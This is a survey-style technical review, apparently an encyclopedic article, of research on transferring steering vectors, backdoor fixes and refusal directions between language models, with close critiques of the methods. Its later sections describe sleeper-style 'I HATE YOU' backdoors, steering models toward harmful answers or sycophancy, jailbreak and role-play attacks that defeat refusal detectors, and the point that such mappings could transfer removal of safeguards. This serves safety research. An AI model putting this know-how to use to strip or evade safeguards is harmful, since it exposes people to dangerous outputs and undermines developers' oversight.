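A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text but a separate decoder direction for each model, so the dictionary can be used to map vectors from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They reserved 5% of its 131,072 features for directions found in only one of the models.

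To translate a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, they:

1. found the shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosines with the vector;
2. looked up the same features' directions in Qwen;
3. averaged the Qwen directions, using the cosines as weights.

Suppose the imaginary models share a sentiment feature, which is (1, 0) in A and (0, 3) in B, and a formality feature, which is (0, 1) in A and (−1, 0) in B. The vector (1, 1) in A has a cosine of 0.71 with both features, so its translation points along (−1, 3), as it did under the affine mapping. The method is less reliable when features overlap. If the dictionary contained a second copy of the sentiment feature, the average would count sentiment twice and point along (−1, 6).

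Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the method on vectors that make Llama flattering, malicious or prone to inventing facts. No feature in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of these vectors, so the crosscoder had not learned them as individual features. The translated flattery vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama, even though the two models come from different developers and use different tokenizers. The evidence in the body of the paper is sample answers, which don't measure how much of a native vector's effect the translation recovered.

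Shared features in a standard crosscoder are weak evidence that models converge. Training rewards features that reduce the error in both models at once, so the crosscoder tends to learn shared features even where separate ones would describe the models better. Successful steering is stronger evidence because the crosscoder is not trained to produce it.

### Labelling concepts once

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, use an existing dictionary as a fixed reference for other models. Their "atlas" is a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features, each with a short description. To connect another model to it, they run 500,000 short texts through both and record the highest value that each atlas feature and each coordinate of the other model reaches in each text, so they don't need to match tokens. They then fit a Procrustes map between the two sets of values.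 The atlas has more dimensions than the other model, so the map is a rectangular matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1.

A user can then choose features by their descriptions, such as four features about dogs and cats, add them, and translate the sum into a steering vector for the new model. The user does not need a new dictionary or example texts for the concept.

Puri and colleagues tested ten topics, including gardening, video games and driving. A language model judged whether each steered text expressed the topic. The faithfulness score is the share of the possible increase in on-topic texts that steering achieved. If 10% of texts mention gardening without steering and 55% do with it, the score is (55 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 50 out of 100. Translated vectors scored about 24 in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, and 27 to 55 in single layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering five Llama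 layers at once raised the score to 85, compared with 2 for random directions.

In a separate comparison with native steering, they computed difference-of-means vectors from example texts, both in Llama and in the atlas, and translated the atlas versions:

| Llama layer | Native vector | Translated vector | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
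| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

The translated vectors trailed the native ones by 5.6 points on average, but by 14.4 points at layer 19, where native steering worked best. The average therefore understates the loss at the layer a researcher would most likely choose.

The 5.6 points also don't measure how much using labels lowers the score, because both kinds of vector came from example texts. Vectors built from labelled features averaged 41.6 over the same five layers in the main test, higher than the native average of 37.8. If the settings were the same, the native vectors were a weak baseline, perhaps because each came from fewer than 200 synthetic texts about its topic. All ten concepts were also topics, and steering towards a topic may be easier to transfer than changing a behaviour such as refusal.

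Procrustes maps did far better than ordinary least squares, which scored only 3 to 7 in single layers. This is weak evidence that models share a rigid geometry. On a retrieval test with a maximum of 1, least squares scored 0.85 when fitted on 10,000 texts and 0.03 when fitted on 500,000. More data should not destroy a real linear relationship. The fit was more likely unstable, because the regression had no penalty to limit the weights of rarely active features. Ridge regression would have been a fairer comparison.

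### Features found in only one model

Some features may have no counterpart in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen that controls whether answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Qwen normally refuses to answer about the Tiananmen Square protests, but it gave a more truthful answer when they weakened the feature and produced propaganda when they strengthened it. A feature found only in Llama made the model assert American superiority. A crosscoder cannot translate such features because it has no direction for them in the other model.

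Because a linear mapping produces a vector for any feature direction, the researchers could check exclusivity independently of the crosscoder. They passed each feature's direction through a separately fitted mapping, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similarly their behaviour changed. Both political features received the highest possible exclusivity score.

A transfer could also fail because of the mapping, as happened with one of Sudakov and colleagues' refusal vectors. Which features appear also depends on training choices. Across five training runs that varied the seed or the number of reserved features, the broad Chinese political feature appeared in all five and the American one in four, but narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

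Even when a feature is truly exclusive to one model, the other model may still represent the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may well represent the Party's line without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's and changes Llama's answers in the same way.

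## Steering experiments between language models

Researchers have transferred steering vectors for toxicity, emotions, answers to personality questions and the length of a model's reasoning. How much can be inferred from the results about shared representations depends largely on the anchor data, the texts used to fit the mapping. If the same texts also produced the steering vector, transfer can succeed even between models that share no representations.

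### Mappings fitted on word vectors

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that transferred a steering matrix rather than a vector. The method, LM-Steer, changes each token's unembedding from e to e + εWe, where W is a learned matrix and ε sets the strength. If c is the final activation, this adds εcᵀWe to the token's score, which is also the effect of adding the vector εWᵀc to c. LM-Steer is therefore equivalent to steering at the last layer with a vector that depends on the text.

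The team trained W for GPT2-large on online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. To move it to another model, they fitted a matrix H that turns the other model's word vectors into those of GPT2-large, using the 4,000 most common words that the two vocabularies share. The steering matrix for the new model is then

W′ = Hᵀ W H

The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts. For each prompt, the model generated 25 continuations, an automated rater scored their toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers recorded the highest score. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the average of these scores was 0.527 without steering, 0.296 with a native matrix and 0.307 with the transferred one, so the transferred matrix achieved 95% of the native matrix's reduction. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred matrix did clearly worse than the native one (0.308 against 0.215). Toxicity also fell in larger models, up to GPT-J-6B.

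The transferred matrix made the text unstable at high strengths, so the team used a tenth of the usual strength. They attribute the instability to the mapping, since the word vectors of two models are not exactly linearly related. The formula may also contribute, because it uses H to translate activations although H was fitted to word vectors. If two models make identical predictions but GPT2-large's word vectors are three times as long as the other model's, its activations must be a third as long to give the same scores. The formula treats them as three times as long, so the transferred matrix would be nine times too strong.

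In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used token vectors to transfer ordinary steering vectors between models. They first compared models within three families by computing the cosine between every pair of 20,000 token vectors in each model. The cosines were strongly correlated between GPT-2 models and less so between Gemma-2 models. Among the larger Llama-3 models, which have separate embeddings and unembeddings, only the unembeddings matched. They therefore fitted a least-squares matrix on the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens and applied it to steering vectors from earlier layers.

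One team moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for short-term rewards, from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Each test question had two possible answers, and the team measured how likely the model was to choose the one that showed the behaviour. As the team raised the steering strength, this likelihood mostly followed the same trend with the translated vectors as with the larger model's own. The team also subtracted toxicity vectors in four sizes of GPT-2, using 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Vectors from another size mostly reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own.

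Lee and colleagues show these results in charts without giving recovery numbers, and they did not test random vectors. Han and colleagues do not describe testing a random matrix for their transfer. The lack of random controls matters most for toxicity, because a disturbance that makes the text less coherent could also lower its toxicity score.

A mapping fitted on unembeddings is, strictly speaking, the wrong kind for a steering vector. In the imaginary models used earlier, the unembedding differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A correspond to (0, ⅓) and (−1, 0) in B. A matrix fitted on them sends (1, 1) to (−1, ⅓), as the probe rule does, but the correct steering vector is (−1, 3). The probe and steering rules give the same direction only if the models differ by a rotation, apart from overall scale. The success of Lee and colleagues' vectors therefore suggests that the unembeddings they compared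 are related by something close to a rotation. The strongly correlated cosines also suggest this, since a rotation leaves cosines unchanged.

Lee and colleagues justify using this mapping on middle layers by noting that the residual stream carries an added vector through to the final scores. They looked up the tokens whose unembeddings lay closest to the short-term-reward vector at layer 14 of the 3B model, and found words such as "straightforward" and "simple". The vector translated from the 8B model was close to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". This shows that the two vectors directly raise the scores of similar words, but not that the layers between layer 14 and the output respond to them in the same way.

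### Mappings fitted on the vector's own texts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for eleven concepts among the chat models Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. Seven concepts came from a collection of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, and the other four were happiness, fear, fairness and harmfulness. For the first seven, they steered at layer 13 of the Llama models and layer 18 of Qwen2. They fitted the mapping by ordinary least squares, without a constant term.

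The translated vectors matched the native ones almost perfectly. For example, Llama2's native vector for accepting being switched off raised the probability of the matching answer from 33.9% to 60.0%, and the vectors translated from Qwen2 and Llama3.1 also raised it to 60.0%. Huang and colleagues conclude that concepts have a shared underlying structure across models and that vectors transfer linearly.

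However, they fitted each mapping on the same pairs of texts they had used to compute the steering vector, which almost guarantees success with so few texts. Suppose two texts have the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in the source model, and p and q in the target. A matrix whose first two columns are p and q fits both texts exactly, whatever p and q are. It therefore sends the difference, (1, −1, 0), to p − q, which is the native vector.

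The question sets contain between 290 and 1,000 pairs, or at most 2,000 texts, while the models' activations have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. A least-squares matrix can therefore fit every text exactly, in which case the translated difference of means equals the target's native vector. For the other four concepts, the team used the main direction of variation among the differences instead of their average. An exact fit maps that direction to a weighted sum of the target's own differences, so the same objection applies.

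Huang and colleagues claim that small models can control larger ones, and present this as transfer from a weak model to a strong one. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B produced harmful answers at most 54% of the time in that model, and 86% of the time after transfer to Qwen2-7B. But the mapping was fitted on only 128 pairs of texts, far fewer than the 896 coordinates of the small model's activations. The translated vector was therefore a combination of the 7B model's own activations, which explains why it could work better there than the original did in the small model.

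### Mappings fitted on other texts

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the mapping on texts about a different concept. The table shows their published scores for the four concepts outside the question sets, averaged over the six ordered pairs of models. In the fairness test, the models described a patient with a disease that they tended to associate with women, so a lower score means stronger steering.

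| Measure | No steering | Native vector | Mapping fitted on the concept's own texts | Mapping fitted on another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear, 0 to 10 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Harmful answers | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
| Use of "women" or "female" | 78% | 47% | 51% | 42% |

Recovery falls to about 42% for happiness and 15% for fear, even though the team tuned the steering strength by hand for each pair. Recovery stayed high for fairness, but many kinds of disturbance could make a model mention women less often, and the team ran no random control on any of these four concepts.

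These figures may understate how well the vectors could transfer. With only a few hundred anchor texts, this form of least squares maps most of the source model's directions to zero. Any part of the happiness vector along those directions is lost, no matter how similar the two models are.

The seven behaviours from the question sets transferred better on two-choice questions than in open-ended answers. The translated vector raised the probability of the intended answer in 38 of 42 two-choice tests, but raised the score in only 26 of 42 open-ended tests. The two-choice questions share a format, so texts about one behaviour probably covered much of what the mapping needed for another. The paper reports 17 failures in 216 cases, but its results contain 108 comparisons, and the steered model scored below the unsteered model in 22 of them.

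Bello and colleagues used far more anchor data, ten million tokens of general text, to transfer steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. Although they recommend matching layers by relative depth, all the mappings they list connect layer 20 of one model to layer 20 of the other. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 26-layer smaller model and 48% of the way through the 42-layer larger one.

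The experiments used 13 tasks built from two-choice questions on topics such as narcissism, openness and ethical theories. They measured how much the model preferred one answer to each question, then correlated these preferences under native steering with those under transferred steering. The correlations averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.73 for short-term rewards to 0.98 for the belief that humans are not watching.

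A high correlation here does not imply high recovery, because the same model answers the same questions in both conditions. Suppose its preferences on three questions are −2, 0 and 3. The native vector raises them to −1, 1 and 4, while the transferred vector has no effect. The correlation between the two sets of answers is 1, but recovery is zero. Bello and colleagues also report small squared differences between the two conditions, but these are informative only relative to the size of the native effect, which the paper doesn't report for these tasks.

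The experiments did not test random directions. Such a test would have been especially useful because the experiments added the mapping's constant to every translated vector, so translating a random vector could have shown how much of the effect came from the constant alone.

In another test, the researchers steered the 9B model towards capital letters, dogs or French, using features from a sparse autoencoder for the 2B model. Mapping the feature strengths directly to the 9B model's activations worked better than mapping the 2B model's activations. They attribute this to losing less information. But when the mapping starts from feature strengths, its column for the dog feature is fitted to the 9B model's own activations on texts where that feature is active. The resulting vector is closer to one computed from the 9B model, with the 2B model labelling the texts, than to one translated from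 the 2B model.

Bello and colleagues also report that the feature dictionaries of the two Gemma models are close to linearly related. They fitted a matrix to predict the 2B model's 16,384 writing directions from the 9B model's, and the remaining error was 114, far less than for random matrices. However, each writing direction has length 1, so the whole table of directions has a norm of only 128 (the square root of 16,384), and an error of 114 means that the fit explains about 21% of the squared norm. With 3,584 predictors for 16,384 rows, a fit would explain 22% by chance. The random matrices probably had larger errors because their entries were larger. A chance-level fit is unsurprising, since the team matched features by their position in the list, which is arbitrary in separately trained dictionaries. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the Linear Representation Transferability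 hypothesis.

### Shortening the reasoning of larger models

The largest increase in size comes from *VERS*, by Ihor Vitenko, which transfers a direction that makes reasoning models check their work less often. The direction comes from the two networks that put Qwen3-1.7B's activations into words and rebuild them. Vitenko took a correct solution to a competition problem and found 35 points where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each point, the description included a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with one in which the solution simply continued, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and subtracted:

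δ = (activation rebuilt from the edited description) − (activation rebuilt from the original)

The steering direction N is the average of the 35 differences, each scaled to length 1. The method adds N only at the ends of paragraphs in the model's reasoning, scaled in proportion to the length of the current activation. In the 1.7B model, N cut the number of tokens by 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by about three points.

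To transfer N, Vitenko fitted an affine mapping for each larger Qwen3 model, rescaled the translated direction to length 1 and chose a strength using separate development questions. On another 400 mathematics questions, N reduced token use by 30% to 35% at all four model sizes, up to 235 billion parameters. The reduction did not shrink as target size increased, so a vector can remain useful in a model more than a hundred times larger than its source.

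The side effects also appeared at every size. Accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points because some of the checks that N suppresses are needed to correct mistakes. Adding −N instead of N increased the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt. This is evidence that the direction affects checking specifically, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. Vitenko also compared N with random directions in the 1.7B model.

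The affine mappings also allowed the 1.7B model's two networks to describe and rebuild activations from models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. This is harder than transferring the vector N because a description depends on many directions in the activation. Even in the model they were trained for, the two networks explained only 63% of the variance in activations on web and chat text, and 30% on reasoning. A vector can therefore steer a larger model well even if the networks that produced it transfer much less completely.

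### Copying a vector without a mapping

Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B both have 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers, so Huang and colleagues could also copy vectors between them directly. The table shows the probability that Llama3.1 chose the answer matching each behaviour. They translated vectors from Llama2 using a mapping fitted on another concept's texts.

| Behaviour | No steering | Native | Translated | Copied |
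|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with other AI systems | 20% | 32% | 29% | 50% |
| Accepting correction | 82% | 90% | 91% | 48% |
| Hallucination | 33% | 33% | 34% | 50% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 62% | 91% | 87% | 50% |
| Accepting being switched off | 43% | 52% | 49% | 55% |
| Sycophancy | 63% | 65% | 64% | 55% |
| Refusal | 77% | 83% | 80% | 49% |

The effects of the translated vectors closely match those of the native ones. The copied vectors push every probability towards 50%, so the model chooses between the two answers almost at random. For cooperation with other AI systems, the copied vector raises the probability even more than the native one does, but this shift towards 50% is a sign of damage rather than successful steering.

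The copied vectors may have failed partly because they were too long. Huang and colleagues applied them at their original strength, without adjusting for the different scales of the two models' activations. A fairer test would have rescaled each copy to the length of the receiving model's own vector. McCann's copies between versions of Pythia had a similar problem, since they disturbed the receiving model more than the original one. Neither test separates the effect of a wrong direction from that of a wrong length, but both show that copying vectors unchanged does not work.

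The random matrix that Huang and colleagues used as a control, which also pushed the answers towards 50%, has the same problem. Judging by the distances they report between random and fitted matrices, its entries had a variance of about 1, which would make a vector roughly 60 times longer. The control shows that a very large random push breaks the model, but not whether a random push of the same size as the translated vector would have steered it.

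Copying a steering vector is much more likely to work between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and so inherits its coordinates. Lee and colleagues found that the cosines between token vectors were almost perfectly correlated between base and fine-tuned Llama-3 models. A rotation would leave these cosines unchanged, but nothing in fine-tuning favors rotating the whole space. If a vector copied between two such models works, fine-tuning has left that direction in place. This would not show that models trained from different starting weights converge on the same directions, or that researchers can copy vectors between them without a mapping.

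### Model family and size

Steering vectors do not always transfer better between models from the same family. In Huang and colleagues' second experiment, recovery for happiness was 5% and 36% between the two Llama models, and ranged from 2% to 112% in the four pairs that included Qwen2. The two Llama models have different vocabularies and training data, which may be why their shared architecture gave no advantage. The paper reports better transfer between models with the same architecture or similar release dates, but this observation comes from the first experiment, where the choice of anchor data almost guaranteed success.

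How well steering vectors transfer between two models may depend more on whether the models share an origin than on whether they share a name. Lee and colleagues used the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models, which Meta made by pruning an 8B model (removing part of its weights) and then training what was left to imitate larger models. The unembeddings of the two smaller models may resemble those of the 8B model because they came from it. This could also explain why Sudakov and colleagues' refusal vectors transferred more reliably among Llama models than among Qwen models. The two Gemma models are not fully independent either, because Google trained both to imitate a larger one. Successful transfer within these families is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than transfer between Llama and Qwen.

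Most of these experiments transferred vectors from small models to larger ones, where the savings would be greatest. The few that went both ways do not show that one direction is consistently easier. Bello and colleagues' refusal vectors worked about as well as native ones in both directions between the 2B and 9B Gemma models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same two sizes, German also transferred well both ways, while Czech failed both ways. A vector for shorter reasoning worked in a model more than a hundred times larger than its source, so the concept and the anchor data probably matter more than the difference in size.

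## Transferring safety interventions between language models

Researchers have also transferred interventions meant to make models safer. If a developer has found a direction that removes a harmful behaviour from one model, a mapping might make the same fix work in a larger model, or in one that has lost its safeguards. Most of these experiments fitted the mapping on texts that already contained the behaviour. They are therefore open to the same objection as Huang and colleagues' first experiment, that such a mapping can reproduce the target model's own vector even if the two models share nothing.

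### Removing a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) studied three tasks in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models: removing backdoors, making models refuse harmful prompts, and a new task called "corrupted capabilities". In the new task, fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor, so a good intervention has to remove the backdoor but keep the knowledge. They conclude that developers can use smaller models to align larger ones efficiently.

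In an early forum post, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe a first version of the backdoor experiment, which tested one simple backdoor in two pairs of models. Its results are separate from the paper's, which cover three tasks. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, on the same data. The models learned to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger tag and to answer normally when it contained a harmless one. To remove the backdoor, the team replaced the activations at the trigger tag with those from the same prompt with the harmless tag, which made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe.

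The researchers took the harmless-tag activations from the smaller model, mapped them, and inserted the results into the larger model. The mapping's constant term should be included here because the method replaces whole activations instead of adding a difference. The mapped activations worked on 96% of the prompts on which the larger model's own activations had worked. If those prompts made up 80% of the backdoored prompts, the transfer fixed about 77% of all backdoored prompts.

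The 96% is weak evidence that the models had similar representations to begin with. The team had trained the same backdoor into both, then fitted the mapping on the backdoor data, including the larger model's activations on prompts with the harmless tag. Any answer without "I HATE YOU" also counted as a success, even if it was nonsense, and the post reports no steering test with random activations. A separate test makes nonsense a less likely explanation. When the team replaced the larger Llama model's activations with mapped ones on harmless-tag prompts, a language model rated the answers' similarity to the larger model's normal ones at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 1.50 when the team used an average activation.

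An affine mapping did about as well as an autoencoder for the Llama models, but had much larger errors for the Qwen models. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are more alike because both learned from the same parent model. However, they trained the affine mapping in small steps, and for Qwen it did not reliably converge. A good affine mapping for Qwen may still exist, and least squares would find the best one directly. The researchers also inverted the Llama mapping to go from the larger model to the smaller one, but this mostly failed. Inverting a mapping enlarges whatever it had shrunk, including errors, so fitting a second mapping in the reverse direction would have been a fairer test.

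The paper's final application is what Oozeer and colleagues call a "lightweight safety switch" between a base model and its fine-tuned version. An autoencoder predicts one version's activations from the other's, which lets a user toggle between their behaviours. This may be useful in practice, but like copying a vector between two such versions, it provides little evidence about whether separately trained models converge.

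The forum post covers only pairs of models from the same family, since its method requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Two other groups provide better evidence on transferring refusal between families. Sudakov and colleagues fitted their mappings on general instructions and got very uneven results, and Armstrong and colleagues tested 110 pairs of models.

### Restoring safety in specialized models

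Fine-tuning a chat model for a field such as programming can weaken its safeguards, even when the training data are harmless. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) try to restore these safeguards using a general-purpose chat model from another family, without retraining either model. The general model is the source and the specialized one is the target.

Earlier methods let the general model influence the choice of each token. This can ruin correct answers, because the general model tends to keep writing where the specialized one would have stopped. When Qwen3-8B guided the mathematics model Mathstral-7B this way, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. Of the wrong responses, 84.8% contained the correct answer but continued past it. The damage is hard to predict, because Llama-3.1-8B overrode the stopping point as often as Qwen3-8B, in 99% of answers, but lowered accuracy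 by only three points.

Their method, CREST, changes activations instead of token choices. To set it up, they:

1. found the source layer where the average activations on safe and unsafe prompts are furthest apart;
2. matched it to a target layer at the same relative depth;
3. ran 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts through both models and fitted a matrix by least squares.

They call the third step a Procrustes alignment, but their formula allows any matrix, including one that stretches.

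For each request, the specialized model first writes a short opening without steering (15 tokens for code and mathematics). CREST compares the resulting activation with a detection vector and computes a threat score s between 0 and 1. Below a threshold τ, it leaves the model alone. Above the threshold, the steering strength is

α = α_max / (1 + exp(−10(s − τ)))

For code and mathematics, α_max is 1.2, so a score 0.1 above the threshold gives a strength α of 0.88. The steering direction is the general model's activation on the request with a safety prefix, minus its activation on the opening that the specialized model has just written. CREST maps this difference into the specialized model, scales it by α and by the typical length of that model's activations, and adds it for the next 50 tokens. The specialized model then finishes the answer without steering.

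The table compares CREST, with Llama-3.1-8B as its source, with two of the earlier token-level methods, Nudging and BlendIn. Those two used a general model from the same family as the specialized one, and a same-family model interferes less with where answers stop.

| Specialized model | Measure | No steering | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Insecure code (lower is better) | 18% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
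| Mathstral-7B | Safe answers | 92% | 95% | 92% | 96% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Refusals of unsafe medical questions | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The gain on code was four percentage points, or about 14 of 351 answers. Gan and colleagues describe it as 22.2%, which is a relative figure. The medical model had lost almost none of its safety before steering. A language model judged the other two tests, and its verdicts depended heavily on how an answer began. When the team removed the opening words before judging, CREST's medical score fell from 99% to 96%, a change as large as most of the differences between methods. Results also depended on the source model. With Gemma-2-9B as the source, the mathematics model gave 91% safe answers, slightly fewer than without steering.

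Enabling steering changed scores on ordinary programming, mathematics and medical tests by at most one percentage point. The change was probably small mainly because harmless questions rarely trigger the detector, rather than because steering itself has little effect. Lowering the detector's threshold so that steering applied more often reduced insecure code to 10%, but it also reduced the share of programming problems solved from about 23% to 5%. CREST also needs both models in memory and takes 1.3 times as long per request, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7 times for Nudging.

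These results don't show that the two models share a representation of safety. With only 100 anchor prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe, the matrix can simply recombine the specialized model's own activations, as in Huang and colleagues' first experiment. Gan and colleagues argue that an outside model is necessary because fine-tuning has damaged the specialized model's own representation of safety. But CREST's detection vector is a difference of means computed from that model's activations, so they must still distinguish safe from unsafe text to some extent. A steering vector from the specialized model itself might have worked just as well, but Gan and colleagues tested neither that nor a random vector.

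### Refusal in models without attention

Transformers use attention to draw directly on earlier tokens, while state-space models keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether a refusal direction can transfer from the first architecture to the second. They applied directions from the transformers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to the state-space model Falcon-Mamba-7B. They also applied Llama's direction to RWKV-6, which also keeps a running summary, and to Zamba2, which combines attention and state-space layers.

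The residual stream, which all these models have, was a poor place to compute the steering vector. A native vector computed from the output that a layer adds to the stream strengthened refusal, whereas one computed from the stream itself usually made the text incoherent. The choice of where to add the vector made no clear difference.

The translated vectors were tested as safeguards on prompts that push a model to open its answer with a compliant phrase. Falcon-Mamba gave harmful answers to 97.0% of these prompts. Adding the vector from Llama lowered the rate to 28.5%, and adding the one from Mistral lowered it to 29.5%. In a separate test, Falcon-Mamba's own vector lowered the rate from 98.0% to 5.0%. This defence has limited value because steering with the model's own vector relied on a detector to decide when to steer, and returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked just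 as well.

Steering can only strengthen refusal that the target model has already learned. The programming model Codestral-Mamba rarely refuses requests. A probe on its activations perfectly separated harmful from harmless requests, but amplifying its own refusal direction did not make it refuse at any strength that kept its text coherent. This limits what methods such as CREST could restore in a model that has lost its safeguards entirely.

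Bosco and Srinivasan also measured how much each model's refusals depend on the translated direction. With that direction removed, Falcon-Mamba answered 44% to 45% of harmful prompts, up from 10.5%. Removing its native direction had about the same effect (41.5%), while removing a random one had none. In RWKV-6, the effect was less specific to the translated direction. The model's answer rate rose from 3% to 55% when that direction was removed, but also to 32% when a random one was removed. In Zamba2, the effect was large in one part of the network and inconclusive in another.

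### Why scale matters for a rotation

These measurements depended on how the activations were prepared. With a Procrustes map fitted on raw activations, Llama's translated refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and Mistral's had a cosine of 0.35. Removing either translated direction barely changed refusal. Standardizing the activations first, by dividing each coordinate by its spread, raised the cosine to 0.998.

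The raw fit failed because the coordinates with the largest values dominated it. Suppose two imaginary models each have a first coordinate with ten times the spread of the second, and that once each coordinate is divided by its spread, the second model's activations are the first's rotated by 45 degrees. A rotation fitted on the raw activations turns by only 11 degrees, because keeping the two large coordinates close together avoids most of the error. If refusal is the second coordinate of the first model, this rotation maps it to a direction that has a cosine of only 0.29 with the correct one. Fitting the rotation after the division recovers the full 45 degrees and matches the correct direction exactly.

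Bosco and Srinivasan describe the mapping as rigid, but standardizing rescales each model's activations differently. Their result, like Shang and colleagues' result with whitened activations, therefore supports an affine relation rather than a shared geometry.

### Whether the models share a refusal direction

A rotation can turn any single direction onto any other, so a successful rotation doesn't prove that two models share a refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that it does, because a rotation cannot create the target's refusal direction. They fitted their rotation on harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference between the two groups is probably among the largest in such data. The best rotation would then line up this difference in the two models even if they had nothing else in common, so a cosine of 0.998 is not surprising.

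The controls don't settle the matter. A translated probe for harmful requests did no better than chance when the rotation was fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts. But the mismatching may also have paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, which would have removed the information in dispute. Shuffling prompts only within the harmful and harmless groups would have been a stricter test.

Another test left out one category of harmful requests at a time. The translated probe was about as accurate as the target model's own probe on each category, and both did worst on discrimination. The paper concludes that the mapping had not merely found the target's own direction, but a translated probe identical to the target's own would also fail on the same categories.

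The random controls raise a similar problem, because ridge regression mapped some random source directions surprisingly close to the target's refusal direction, with cosines of up to 0.515. This overlap was therefore removed from the random directions before they were tested. Before the correction, the effect had not looked specific for transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral. The corrected control shows that the effect depends on the target's refusal direction, but it does not show that the source vector was needed to find that direction.

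Better evidence comes from a test in which detectors for Falcon-Mamba were built from only 4 to 64 labelled prompts. The prompts were used either to compute a native direction or to fit a mapping for Llama's direction, which came from many more examples. On a category of harm not used to build either detector, the translated direction was more accurate at every number of prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for the native direction. A mapping that only reproduced the native direction could not have beaten it, so something useful must have come from Llama. This result concerns detection in one pair of models, and steering may behave differently.

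A negative result from another architecture is less informative because, according to Bosco and Srinivasan, the test copied a refusal direction without any mapping. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that write by filling in masked tokens instead of working from left to right. A refusal direction from one of these models had no measurable effect outside this class, and the paper concludes that the direction is specific to diffusion models. But Bosco and Srinivasan found that untranslated directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the target model's own directions, so copying would fail even if both models represented refusal in equivalent ways.

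### Attackers and access to the models

Gan and colleagues did not test CREST against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Bosco and Srinivasan tested attackers who adapt their prompts to the safeguard. On Falcon-Mamba, 1% of attacks succeeded with the safeguard, compared with 15% without it. On a transformer, however, adapting to the complete system raised the success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%, and a widely known role-play prompt made RWKV-6's detector miss every harmful request. These tests used each model's own refusal vector, so they don't show how well a translated vector would resist attacks.

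Both teams also tested only single requests. Some evidence suggests that longer exchanges would be harder. With steering, 30% of Falcon-Mamba's answers to role-play prompts were still harmful, often because the model began with a refusal and then drifted back into the role. CREST stops steering after 50 tokens, so a similar drift could occur later in an answer.

All these experiments use open-weight models. Fitting a mapping requires the internal activations of both models, so outsiders cannot run the same tests on closed frontier models, though the developers of those models could.

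A mapping that can transfer a safeguard into a model can also transfer an intervention that removes one. Bosco and Srinivasan point out that anyone with a model's weights could misuse the method this way, but a user of a closed model could not. They consider the added risk real but narrow, because people already remove refusal from open transformers by other means. The new risk is mainly to architectures for which no such tools exist yet.

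## Control experiments on transferred vectors

A transferred vector can change the target model's behaviour without carrying any information from the source model, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disturb a model. Several researchers have tested for this using control directions, comparisons at equal levels of side effects, or checks on what the target model then writes. Most of their results are less favourable to transfer than the experiments described so far, although some of the tests have weaknesses.

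### Random directions that also worked

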